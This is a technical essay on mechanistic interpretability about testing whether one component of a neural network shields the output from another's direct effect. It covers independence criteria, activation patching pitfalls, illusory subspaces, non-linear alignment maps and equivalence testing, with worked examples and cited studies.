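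Two variables are *structurally independent* given B if their histories have no factor in common, whatever value B takes. The main theorem is that this happens exactly when the variables are independent given B for every choice of probabilities for the factors. The definition therefore excludes independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are fair coins, X₁ is independent of X₁ XOR X₂, but not if X₂ lands heads 51% of the time. X₁ and X₁ XOR X₂ are structurally dependent because X₁ is in both histories.

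Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation also fails on their example of the mean, but it succeeds under Geiger and Pearl's definition because the individual numbers determine the mean. The copied bit is a clearer example of what structural independence adds, because structural independence takes into account which functions the variables are.

But tracking independence better doesn't make a criterion a better test of shielding. In the first example, A is constant once we know B, so its history is empty and A is structurally independent of Y. In the second, learning that B is 0 leaves three possible combinations of X and W, so the values X can take depend on W. The histories of A and Y then both contain X and W, so A and Y are structurally dependent. In both examples, structural independence gives the same wrong answer about shielding as ordinary conditional independence.

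This happens because the factored space contains only states that the network reaches by itself, and the direct effect in the first example depends on a state that the network never reaches. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to neural networks but don't develop the application. One natural step would be to add the values that a researcher forces on A and B as separate factors, so that the space also includes the patched runs.

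### Randomising both components

Independence tests and interventions agree if we change the data distribution by setting A and B at random. For each input, we draw random values for A and B separately, set both components to those values, and record Y. We then test whether A and Y are independent given B and the input.

With B and the input fixed, Y is a function of A alone, so it is independent of A only if it is constant. The test therefore passes exactly when B shields Y from A, over the inputs tested and the values that the random draws can produce.

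We have to randomise both components. If we randomise only A in the first example, B copies the new value, so the conditional mutual information is still 0. If we randomise only B, A has a single value for each input, so it is again 0.

We also have to include the input. Suppose that A and B both copy one fair bit of the input, X is another fair bit, and

Y = A XOR X

Changing A always changes Y, but raising A raises Y when X is 0 and lowers it when X is 1. Across all inputs, Y is 1 half the time whatever A is, so A and Y are independent given B even after we randomise both components. Once we also know X, A determines Y. The table compares the three examples, with mutual information in bits.

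| | Size of A's direct effect | Recorded data, given B | Recorded data, given B and the input | A and B randomised, given B | A and B randomised, given B and the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A + B, with B = A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = B + C, with A = C = X | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = A XOR X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column is right in every row. In practice, a researcher has to run each prompt several times with different values of A and compare the outputs for that prompt. One randomised run per prompt is not enough, because no two runs would then share an input.

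Structural independence handles the XOR example better once the forced values are treated as factors. Given B, the history of Y contains both A's forced value and X, so A and Y are structurally dependent even without conditioning on the input. Repeating the test with a biased X would reveal this dependence experimentally.

Several measures combine information theory with interventions. Ay and Polani's *information flow* is mutual information computed from the probabilities after an intervention instead of the observed ones. Schamberg and colleagues treat its conditional version, which holds B fixed, as a measure of the controlled direct effect. This version correctly gives 1 bit for our first example and 0 for the second. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes that isolating the direct flow requires holding fixed either all the other sources or enough of them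 to block the indirect routes.

Information flow still can't replace the randomised test in a network. It weights each value of A by how often A takes that value while the other variables are held fixed. If those variables include the whole input, A takes only one value and the flow is zero. The researcher therefore has to choose a distribution of values for A.

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of the arrow from A to Y by replacing the value of A that reaches Y with an independent random draw from A's usual distribution, then measuring how far the joint distribution moves. In the first example this gives 1 bit. If A and B are Y's only direct causes and vary independently of each other, the measure equals I(A; Y | B), so conditional mutual information is a reasonable measure in that case. Otherwise, calculating the strength may require knowing how Y responds to combinations of its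 causes' values that never occur. Janzing and colleagues assume this response is known, and say that observational data can't provide it. In a network, we can measure it by forcing the combination and running the network.

### An experiment with coloured digits

In the first counterexample, the recordings fit two networks that respond differently to interventions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues study this problem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, using image classifiers much smaller than language models.

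Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The network outputs whether the selected digit is at least 5. Each digit has a colour between green and red. In the recorded images, digits of 5 or more are always close to red and smaller digits close to green, so a network could answer correctly by using either the digits' shapes or their colours. If we record only whether each digit is at least 5 and whether it is nearer red, these two variables always match, so each screens off the other from the answer.

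Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no method using only recorded data can avoid this problem. If two models fit all the data but disagree on a share d of the allowed interventions, the method receives the same data whichever model is true, so it has no basis for giving different answers. An answer close to one model must be far from the other, so the expected error is at least d/2 for at least one of them. More data does not reduce this bound if the combinations that would distinguish the models never occur, but if they occur even occasionally, enough data will eventually include them.

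The experiment shows both situations. The researchers trained ordinary convolutional networks, then edited one digit at a time by changing its colour or swapping it for a digit on the other side of 5. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the network's answer disagreed with the shape rule, averaged over three training runs.

| Training images | Colour always matches size | 1 digit in 100 has a random colour | 1 digit in 10 has a random colour |
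|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| 1,000 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 | 26.4 | 23.7 | 8.7 |
| 60,000 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 3.2 |

When colour always matched size, the networks trained on 1,000 or more images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their outputs differed from the shape rule on about 26% of edits. The shape rule and the colour rule differ on 26.6% of these edits, so the networks had learned the colour rule almost exactly. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images made no difference. When the data included a few mismatched colours, the networks differed from the shape rule on fewer edits as the number of images grew.

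Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a way to choose interventions that can settle the question. Their method keeps every candidate model that fits the recordings, runs an intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ, and discards those that predicted wrongly. It stops when no allowed intervention up to a chosen size could make the remaining candidates' predictions differ by more than a small tolerance, then certifies the predictions they share. On networks built with one internal unit for each digit, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image at the smaller of the two size limits tested. In all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates, the certificate was correct for every allowed intervention.

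### When a network bypasses the unit

The guarantee can fail if no candidate describes the network. To show this, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with a unit that encodes the pointer's colour but has no effect on the output. A separate part of the network also encodes the colour and determines which digit the network selects. The two parts encode the same colour on every recorded image.

This is the first counterexample in a trained network. Let B be the unit's choice between left and right, and A the choice made by the second part. B screens A off from the output, since A and B always match in the recordings. But overwriting B does not change the output, and all of the pointer's influence goes through A.

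In every candidate model, the unit determines which digit the network selects. The method looks for interventions on which the candidates' predictions differ, so it never chose one specifically to check this shared assumption. When the method could overwrite the unit as well as edit images, 97% of the runs at the larger size limit ended with a certificate that was wrong for some allowed intervention. Twenty further random interventions showed that 69% of these certificates were wrong. Choosing all the interventions at random showed in 97% of runs that no candidate fitted, though this approach generally needs far more interventions.

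When the method used only image edits, all its certificates for these networks were correct. The candidates could describe how the networks respond to new images, but not which part produces the response. A shielding claim is about the parts, so correct predictions for edited inputs are not enough to support it.

In a simpler version with only pure red and pure green digits, the unused unit encoded the pointer's size instead of its colour. It was correct for 99% of the digits whose colour didn't match their size. A researcher who judged the unit by what it represents would have concluded that the network uses shape, although the output depended on colour. When the method could change up to two variables, every certificate that covered both image edits and changes to internal units was wrong. Twenty random interventions revealed the error in 93% of them.

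These networks are easier to test than a language model because their designers gave each digit its own unit. In a language model, the researcher would first have to find the relevant components, and could pick the wrong ones at that stage too.

### What independence criteria are still good for

Dependence in recorded data can sometimes prove a direct effect. Janzing and colleagues point out that if A and Y are dependent given all of Y's other direct causes, only an arrow from A to Y can explain it. In the second example, conditioning on C as well as B removes the dependence and gives the right answer. However, independence doesn't show that the arrow is missing. The test will also rarely detect a direct effect in a transformer, because the output's other direct causes include nearly every other component, and together they may almost determine A.

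Screening off is the right criterion for predicting the output without changing the network. If B screens A off from the output and a monitor already reads B, reading A as well won't improve its predictions, as long as the data stay the same. In the second example, B shields Y from A, but a monitor would still predict Y better by reading both A and B, because A reveals the value of C. Natural latents and the HSIC test also concern what one variable reveals about another in a given distribution, which can be studied without any claim about direct effects.

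Recording activations also takes little compute, so a researcher can use the dependence between components to decide which pairs to patch first. But a low dependence score is a poor reason to leave a pair out, because components that are near copies of each other score low even when both affect the output.

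## Can a network pass the test without shielding?

Forcing A and B to chosen values avoids the errors of independence tests but introduces others. A patch can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, or activate a pathway it doesn't normally use. A researcher can also define B so freely that the definition itself performs computation that the network should perform, or leave an important component out of the test. B can then seem to shield the output from A even though A doesn't ordinarily act through B.

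### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual neurons makes unnatural activations almost unavoidable. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, two of these activations are (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second neuron's value from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Given enough patches, some will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

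Grant and colleagues also tested three methods that researchers use on language models: adding the difference between two class averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of Distributed Alignment Search. With each method, the patched activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

This doesn't make the results wrong, but it can. In one of their examples, a layer with four values h₁ to h₄ feeds three hidden units:

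u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network classifies an input as positive if the three units add up to more than 0. A researcher tries to make it classify negative inputs as positive by adding the average activation for positive inputs minus the average for negative inputs, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
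|---|---|---|---|
| First positive | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second positive | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First negative | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second negative | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First negative, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second negative, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both negative inputs. On the first, however, the whole effect comes from u₃, which no natural input activates. If we move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of the two positive activations, u₃ turns off and the total returns to 0.

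Such side effects may appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class to the network, which it outputs when a separate context signal is strong enough. Without the patch, the signal has to exceed 1.25, but with the patch on the first negative input, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss the side effect.

An unnatural value of B can also hide a direct effect. Suppose A and B write to perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the final normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the output reads only A's direction. Changing A from 1 to 0 then lowers the output by 0.71 when B is 1, but by only 0.07 when B is 15, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

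They also describe harmless cases. If later layers use only the sign of a value, a patch can change its size and create a combination that never occurs naturally, without affecting what those layers compute. Whether an unnatural state matters therefore depends on the claim. A shielding test can't avoid such states altogether, because if B is a copy of A, no input changes A and leaves B unchanged. The researcher can still make sure that each value occurs naturally on its own.

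Researchers can check a result by listing the units that are active in the patched run but on no natural input, or by repeating the patch in varied contexts. Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to the alignment search. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average natural activation with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On simulated data, replacing the usual objective with the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations (how far one set of points has to move, on average, to match the other) from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with smaller distances also worked better on classes left out of the search. A smaller distance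 makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out, and in the example above a modest patch was enough to activate u₃.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

The value at which a researcher holds B can decide the result. There are three common choices:

- *Zero replacement* sets B's output to zero. This removes everything B contributes, including any constant part that later components rely on.
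- *Mean replacement* uses B's average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part and removes what varies between inputs.
- *Resampling* uses the value B takes on another input, chosen at random.

Suppose B is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and

Y = AB(B − 2)

| B held at | Effect of raising A from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero) | 0 |
| 2 (mean) | 0 |
| 1 (resampled) | −1 |
| 3 (resampled) | 3 |

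Replacing B with zero or its mean makes it look as if B shields Y from A, but B never takes either value. Resampling reveals A's direct effect on Y at both values that B does take. As with causal scrubbing, the researcher has to look at the runs separately, because opposite effects can cancel in an average.

An average of natural activations can be a poor substitute for any of them. In Grant and colleagues' network, the two positive activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0, so the network would classify the average as negative.

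Resampled values also have a drawback, because they bring in information from the other input, such as a different name, which may conflict with what the rest of the network is processing. A large effect may then come from the conflict. Even so, resampling fits the definition of shielding best, because the definition covers every value in B's range. Setting B to zero is the right choice for a developer who plans to delete B and wants to know what A will do afterwards.

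### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

When B is a direction in activation space instead of a whole component, a patch can work through a route that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

Y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that no input changes it, although changing it would affect the output.

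Let B be the direction halfway between the first two units, with value (h₁ + h₂)/√2. If we patch B from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and Y becomes 5. The unit h₁ supplied the difference between the two runs, and the patch transferred part of it to h₂. This gives the misleading impression that B carries x to the output.

B even meets the definition of shielding. If we hold B at b, then Y = √2 × b whatever x is. Changing x changes h₃, but holding B fixed forces h₂ to change by exactly enough to cancel this. But x doesn't ordinarily reach the output through B. If we deleted h₁ and h₂, the network would still output x.

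Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small while looking for the position signal that the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers in the Mary-and-John task. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. They also found one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's lead. When the reduction exceeds 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

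| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space don't affect the MLP's output. The disconnected part of the MLP direction lies in those dimensions. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the dimensions that don't affect the Name Movers' queries.

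Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction. The residual-stream direction worked about as well without it, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect, even though the removed part can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that training created a route through the MLP. They expect one to exist in almost any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream.

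They acknowledge another possible reading, in which the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out and patching one direction separates them. The MLP would then be masking its own contribution. They consider this unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in MLPs throughout the model.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed Distributed Alignment Search object to calling these directions illusions. Natural activations vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, and ordinary patching changes those dimensions too. A direction with a disconnected part may therefore reveal something true about how the network represents information.

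Wu and colleagues' most specific argument is that Makelov and colleagues' check would reject the real route in the toy network. Patching h₃ from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 if we first remove the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output. The result is 1.8 because Wu and colleagues left the remaining direction with a length below 1. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to 1 and expect this to make the result worse, but rescaling restores the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in this network, so the toy network can't show whether the check works.

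The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Patching the MLP direction reduced the right name's lead by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a small change. For example, if a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. The right name's average lead was originally about 3.5 logits, so the reduction was less trivial than the one in the example.

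Makelov and colleagues reported similar directions for factual recall, where a patch can make GPT-2 XL output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger here because each direction came from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so it could succeed by carrying over the other prompt's answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search and got accuracies of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original 4.2% and 74.8%. The two groups disagree about what a direction has to do before we can say that the network uses it. Grant and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the reply, later treated the activation of dormant directions as one kind of unnatural activation, which may or may not matter depending on the claim. The MLP result can support a claim about what happens when someone patches that direction, but it is weak evidence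 that the position signal normally passes through the MLP.

To check a direction, a researcher can patch the whole component that contains it, then remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because a signal at a given token can't bypass it.

### Alignment maps that do the computation

Distributed Alignment Search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any function. A sufficiently flexible map can create a B that shields the output. Suppose a layer stores two independent bits, A and X, and later layers compute

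Y = A XOR X

Nothing in the layer shields Y from A. But we could describe the layer's state by A and a new variable B = A XOR X. This loses no information, since A and B together determine X. If we hold B at b and change A, the map from A and B back to the layer's state adjusts X so that A XOR X remains b. Y doesn't change, so B passes the test perfectly. But the map has computed A XOR X, which the network doesn't compute until later.

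Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. If there is no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer has a different hidden state for each input, so no layer loses information.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
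- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers patches whose values come from runs on real inputs. The second assumption lets the map recover the whole input from a hidden state. The third guarantees that the map can then find a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. In the extreme case, the map is a very large lookup table.

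Such a map might exist without being practical to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with rotations and with single neurons. On hierarchical equality, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which suggested where the network stored its variables. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer for the same algorithms. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

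They then tested Pythia language models on the Mary-and-John task. Their small causal model chooses the answer using a variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The maps also fitted the fully trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models to the causal model, though less perfectly, and those models can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training. The maps therefore succeeded even where the theorem's last assumption was false.

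However, a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which only copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps weren't powerful enough. When Sutter and colleagues tested a language-model map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. New names are therefore a useful check, because a map can't rely on memorised combinations of names. Passing on new prompts that reuse the same names is much weaker evidence.

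The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as we would expect if the maps were finding something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar debate in neuroscience, where some researchers consider linear maps too permissive and others consider them too restrictive. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, but the paper reports that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

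Using only linear maps doesn't remove the problem of dormant directions, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear. A researcher can also report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity and run the same search on a network with random weights. If that network passes too, the score is weak evidence of what the trained one computes.

### Components left out of the test

Even with a simple map, the researcher may overlook a component. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, test this with a small model X → B → Y. The system that it is supposed to describe also contains two bits, a and b, which the small model treats as irrelevant:

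Y = B OR (a XOR b)

In ordinary runs, a and b are both 0, so Y equals B. Every patch to B gives the predicted output, and interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But if we hold B at 0 and change a to 1, Y becomes 1, so B doesn't shield the output from a. This is an extreme version of a backup head that is inactive until someone changes another part of the network.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the *causal abstraction error*, which is the average gap between the small model's prediction and what the system does. To compute it, they overwrite one or more variables in the small model and the matching parts of the system. In some runs they also overwrite the parts of the system that the small model leaves out, which should make no difference if the small model is correct.

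They compared the new measure with more than thirty others on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a compiled transformer and an old microprocessor. They also built six explanations with specific faults. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six, and the new measure detected all six. Without its test of omitted parts, the new measure missed both cases in which an omitted variable affected the output. One was the XOR route above, and the other was an unmeasured food resource that changed the size of an animal population.

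One of the remaining faults is in an intermediate variable. The system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the faulty model computes m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Copying m from another run gives the same z in both, because the second error corrects the first. A researcher can find the fault by comparing the values of m, or by setting m to the same number in the system and the model.

The evidence for testing omitted parts is still limited. Only two of the ten benchmark systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, had omitted parts, so the clearest results come from the two faults that Méloux and colleagues built to test this. They also change continuous variables by adding random noise, which can produce unnatural values. In one of their six cases, changing the omitted parts sometimes pushed the system into an unusual state and increased the error of a correct explanation, making it harder to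 distinguish from the faulty one.

In a language model, a researcher could use values from other prompts instead of noise. The result could then depend on whether the omitted components all take their values from the same prompt. If a and b both copied the same input bit, values from one prompt would keep them equal and a XOR b would remain 0, but values from different prompts would sometimes make them differ and open the route. Causal scrubbing draws separate inputs in this way, but the combinations it creates are less natural.

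### Two inputs that are always equal

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a causal model that passes its tests but names the wrong cause. The network has two inputs that are always equal, and only one of them affects the output. We can write a simple version as

h = x₁

Y = h

where the permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The small model is a chain X → Z → Y in which each variable copies the one before it. Suppose we align Z with h, but align X with x₂, which does nothing.

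The test in the post changes one intermediate variable at a time, which here means setting h to 0 or 1. The small model predicts the output correctly in both cases and for both permitted inputs, so it passes the test, but it implies that x₂ causes the output.

Patching several things at once doesn't necessarily reveal the mistake. If we set x₁ and x₂ to the same value, the prediction is still correct. If we also set h, the output simply follows h. The prediction fails only when the two inputs differ and we leave h free:

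| x₁ | x₂ | Network's output | Small model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing either x₂ or x₁ alone is enough to produce one of the last two rows, though the small model leaves out x₁. A joint intervention helps only if it separates the two inputs. The bypassed unit in the coloured-digit networks was missed for a similar reason. A shielding test would catch the error because it checks that changing A alone changes the output, and changing x₂ has no effect.

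But separating x₁ and x₂ requires inputs outside the permitted set. If a researcher rules those out, the remaining tests cannot distinguish the two. One commenter on the post suggested including the condition x₁ = x₂ in the explanation. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but argued that the explanation would still misdescribe how the network produces its output.

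### Several explanations can pass

In the puzzle, a wider set of interventions identifies the real cause. In other cases, there may be no single correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which showed that many different algorithms can fit the same network.

Two shielding claims about Makelov and colleagues' toy network conflict, yet both pass when we test them separately. One is that x reaches the output only through h₃, and the other is that it does so only through B, the direction across h₁ and h₂. Each claim implies that the other's component is irrelevant. But if we hold h₃ at c, the output is c whatever x is, and if we hold B at b, the output is √2 × b whatever x is.

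If we hold both at once, the output is

Y = √2 × b + c − x

Now x has a direct effect of −1. Each component shields the output only while the other can vary. Wu and colleagues explain this by comparing the network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways at once.

The joint test treats both components alike, so it reveals the conflict without resolving it. Deleting units favours h₃, since the network still works without h₁ and h₂ but fails without h₃. This assumes that individual units are the right parts to delete. Makelov and colleagues show that a rotation of the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with values elsewhere in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue against allowing this, because attention heads and MLPs have done different kinds of work in the circuits studied so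 far.

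## How much evidence shows that no direct effect remains?

A measured direct effect is almost never exactly zero, and researchers can usually test only a sample of inputs. To claim shielding, they need a way to decide when the remaining effect is small enough to ignore, which an ordinary significance test doesn't provide. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. A researcher who tested only five prompts could get a non-significant result for almost any pair of components and mistake it for shielding. The independence test of Shi and colleagues has the same weakness.

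### Equivalence testing

*Equivalence testing* starts from the assumption that the effect is not negligible and checks whether the data reject it. The researcher first chooses a *margin*, the largest effect that would count as negligible, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true mean effect is above the margin and that it is at least as far below zero. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the mean effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

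Suppose we measure A's direct effect on 400 inputs, with B held fixed. The mean is 0.02 logits, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1:

standard error = 0.5 / √400 = 0.025

90% interval = 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.025 = −0.02 to 0.06

The interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the mean passes the equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) lists four possible outcomes when a researcher also runs an ordinary test for a difference from zero. The table gives an example of each, with the same standard deviation and margin.

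| Inputs | Mean effect | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.19 | no | not shown |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | yes | no |

With 25 inputs, the result is inconclusive. With 10,000, the effect is real but negligible.

Since a network's runs are repeatable, uncertainty about the direct effect comes only from the choice of inputs. If the claim covers a short list of prompts and the researcher runs them all, the result needs no confidence interval. Otherwise, the researcher has to draw a random sample of inputs from the set that the claim covers.

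Lakens's formulas also give the sample size. If the true mean effect is zero, the test has an 80% chance of passing with

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 214

inputs. Halving the margin quadruples this number.

No formula gives the margin. Tomek and colleagues describe a drug that halves the force of a muscle. For acidity to cause this, the muscle's pH would have to change by about 0.3, so a researcher could cautiously set the margin at 0.1. In a network, the margin could be based on the smallest direct effect that would change the model's answer or make a monitor on B miss something important. When there is no theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect. This makes less sense for a network, where extra runs are often easy to add, so the margin would depend mainly on the computing budget.

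Readers may disagree with the chosen margin, so it helps to report the smallest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this with over 11,000 pairs of trials. In our example, the smallest margin is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.025 = 0.061 logits.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models copy rare and common tokens using different computations, and found no reliable evidence that they do. Depending on the model, their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026. As a control, they trained small transformers to use different components under two different rules, and their methods detected the difference. A shielding test could include a similar control, a pair of components with a known direct effect, to show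 that the test can detect one. But failing to find an effect that the test would probably have detected is weaker evidence against that effect than an interval that excludes it.

### Effects that cancel across inputs

The mean direct effect can pass the test even if the effect on every input is larger than the margin. Suppose the effect is +0.5 logits on 208 of the 400 inputs and −0.5 on the other 192. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.5, as in the example, but every effect has a magnitude five times the margin. If the effects were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, about 84% would still exceed the margin in magnitude.

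A researcher should therefore also report the distribution of effects, including the largest ones and the share of inputs with effects outside the margin. A sample can set an upper limit on this share but can't prove that it is zero. If the effects on 400 random inputs are all within the margin, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of all inputs have effects outside it. If the share were 0.75%, the chance of finding no such input among 400 would be 0.9925⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

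A circuit can differ greatly from the full model on rare inputs. For each of three tasks, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared a published circuit with the full model on all one million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 counterfactual inputs. Each circuit's worst results were much worse than its average. The greater-than circuit had the least extreme failures.

### The choice of output measure

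The same direct effect can look large or negligible depending on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and changing A with B held fixed lowers the correct name's lead by 1 logit. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* in the table measures how much the model's probabilities change, and is zero only if they don't change.

| Original lead | Probability of the right name | Divergence | Does the answer change? |
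|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% → 37.8% | 0.122 | yes |
| 3.5 | 97.1% → 92.4% | 0.020 | no |
| 8 | 99.97% → 99.91% | 0.0002 | no |

With a margin of one percentage point in probability, B would seem to shield the output on prompts where the model is very confident, even though the direct effect on the logits is the same on every prompt. A test that counts only changed answers is even easier to pass. Measuring probability can also hide components that oppose the right answer, because they can hardly lower its probability when it is already near zero.

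Divergence covers the whole output, so it would detect a change that raises both names' scores equally. It also can't be negative, so effects on different inputs can't cancel, and the researcher needs only an upper limit. But for small effects, it is roughly proportional to the square of the change in logits. From an even split between the two names, a change of 0.5 logits gives a divergence of 0.031, and a change of 0.1 gives 0.001. A margin that looks strict may therefore allow a fairly large change in logits.

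The choice of measure has affected results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The ratio measuring how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when effects were measured by probability, but 1.22 when they were measured by logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends comparing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree.

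Different measures of an effect sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly identical maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B using divergence and using similarity to an internal vector. The comparison was visual, though, and agreement about which effects are large doesn't show whether a small one is negligible. Whether measures agree can also depend on the size of the intervention. Asiaee compared compressed versions of an image classifier with the original while swapping some of their internal values between images. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three measures gave statistically indistinguishable results. At 50%, the score was 0.674 using matching answers and 0.578 using a divergence.

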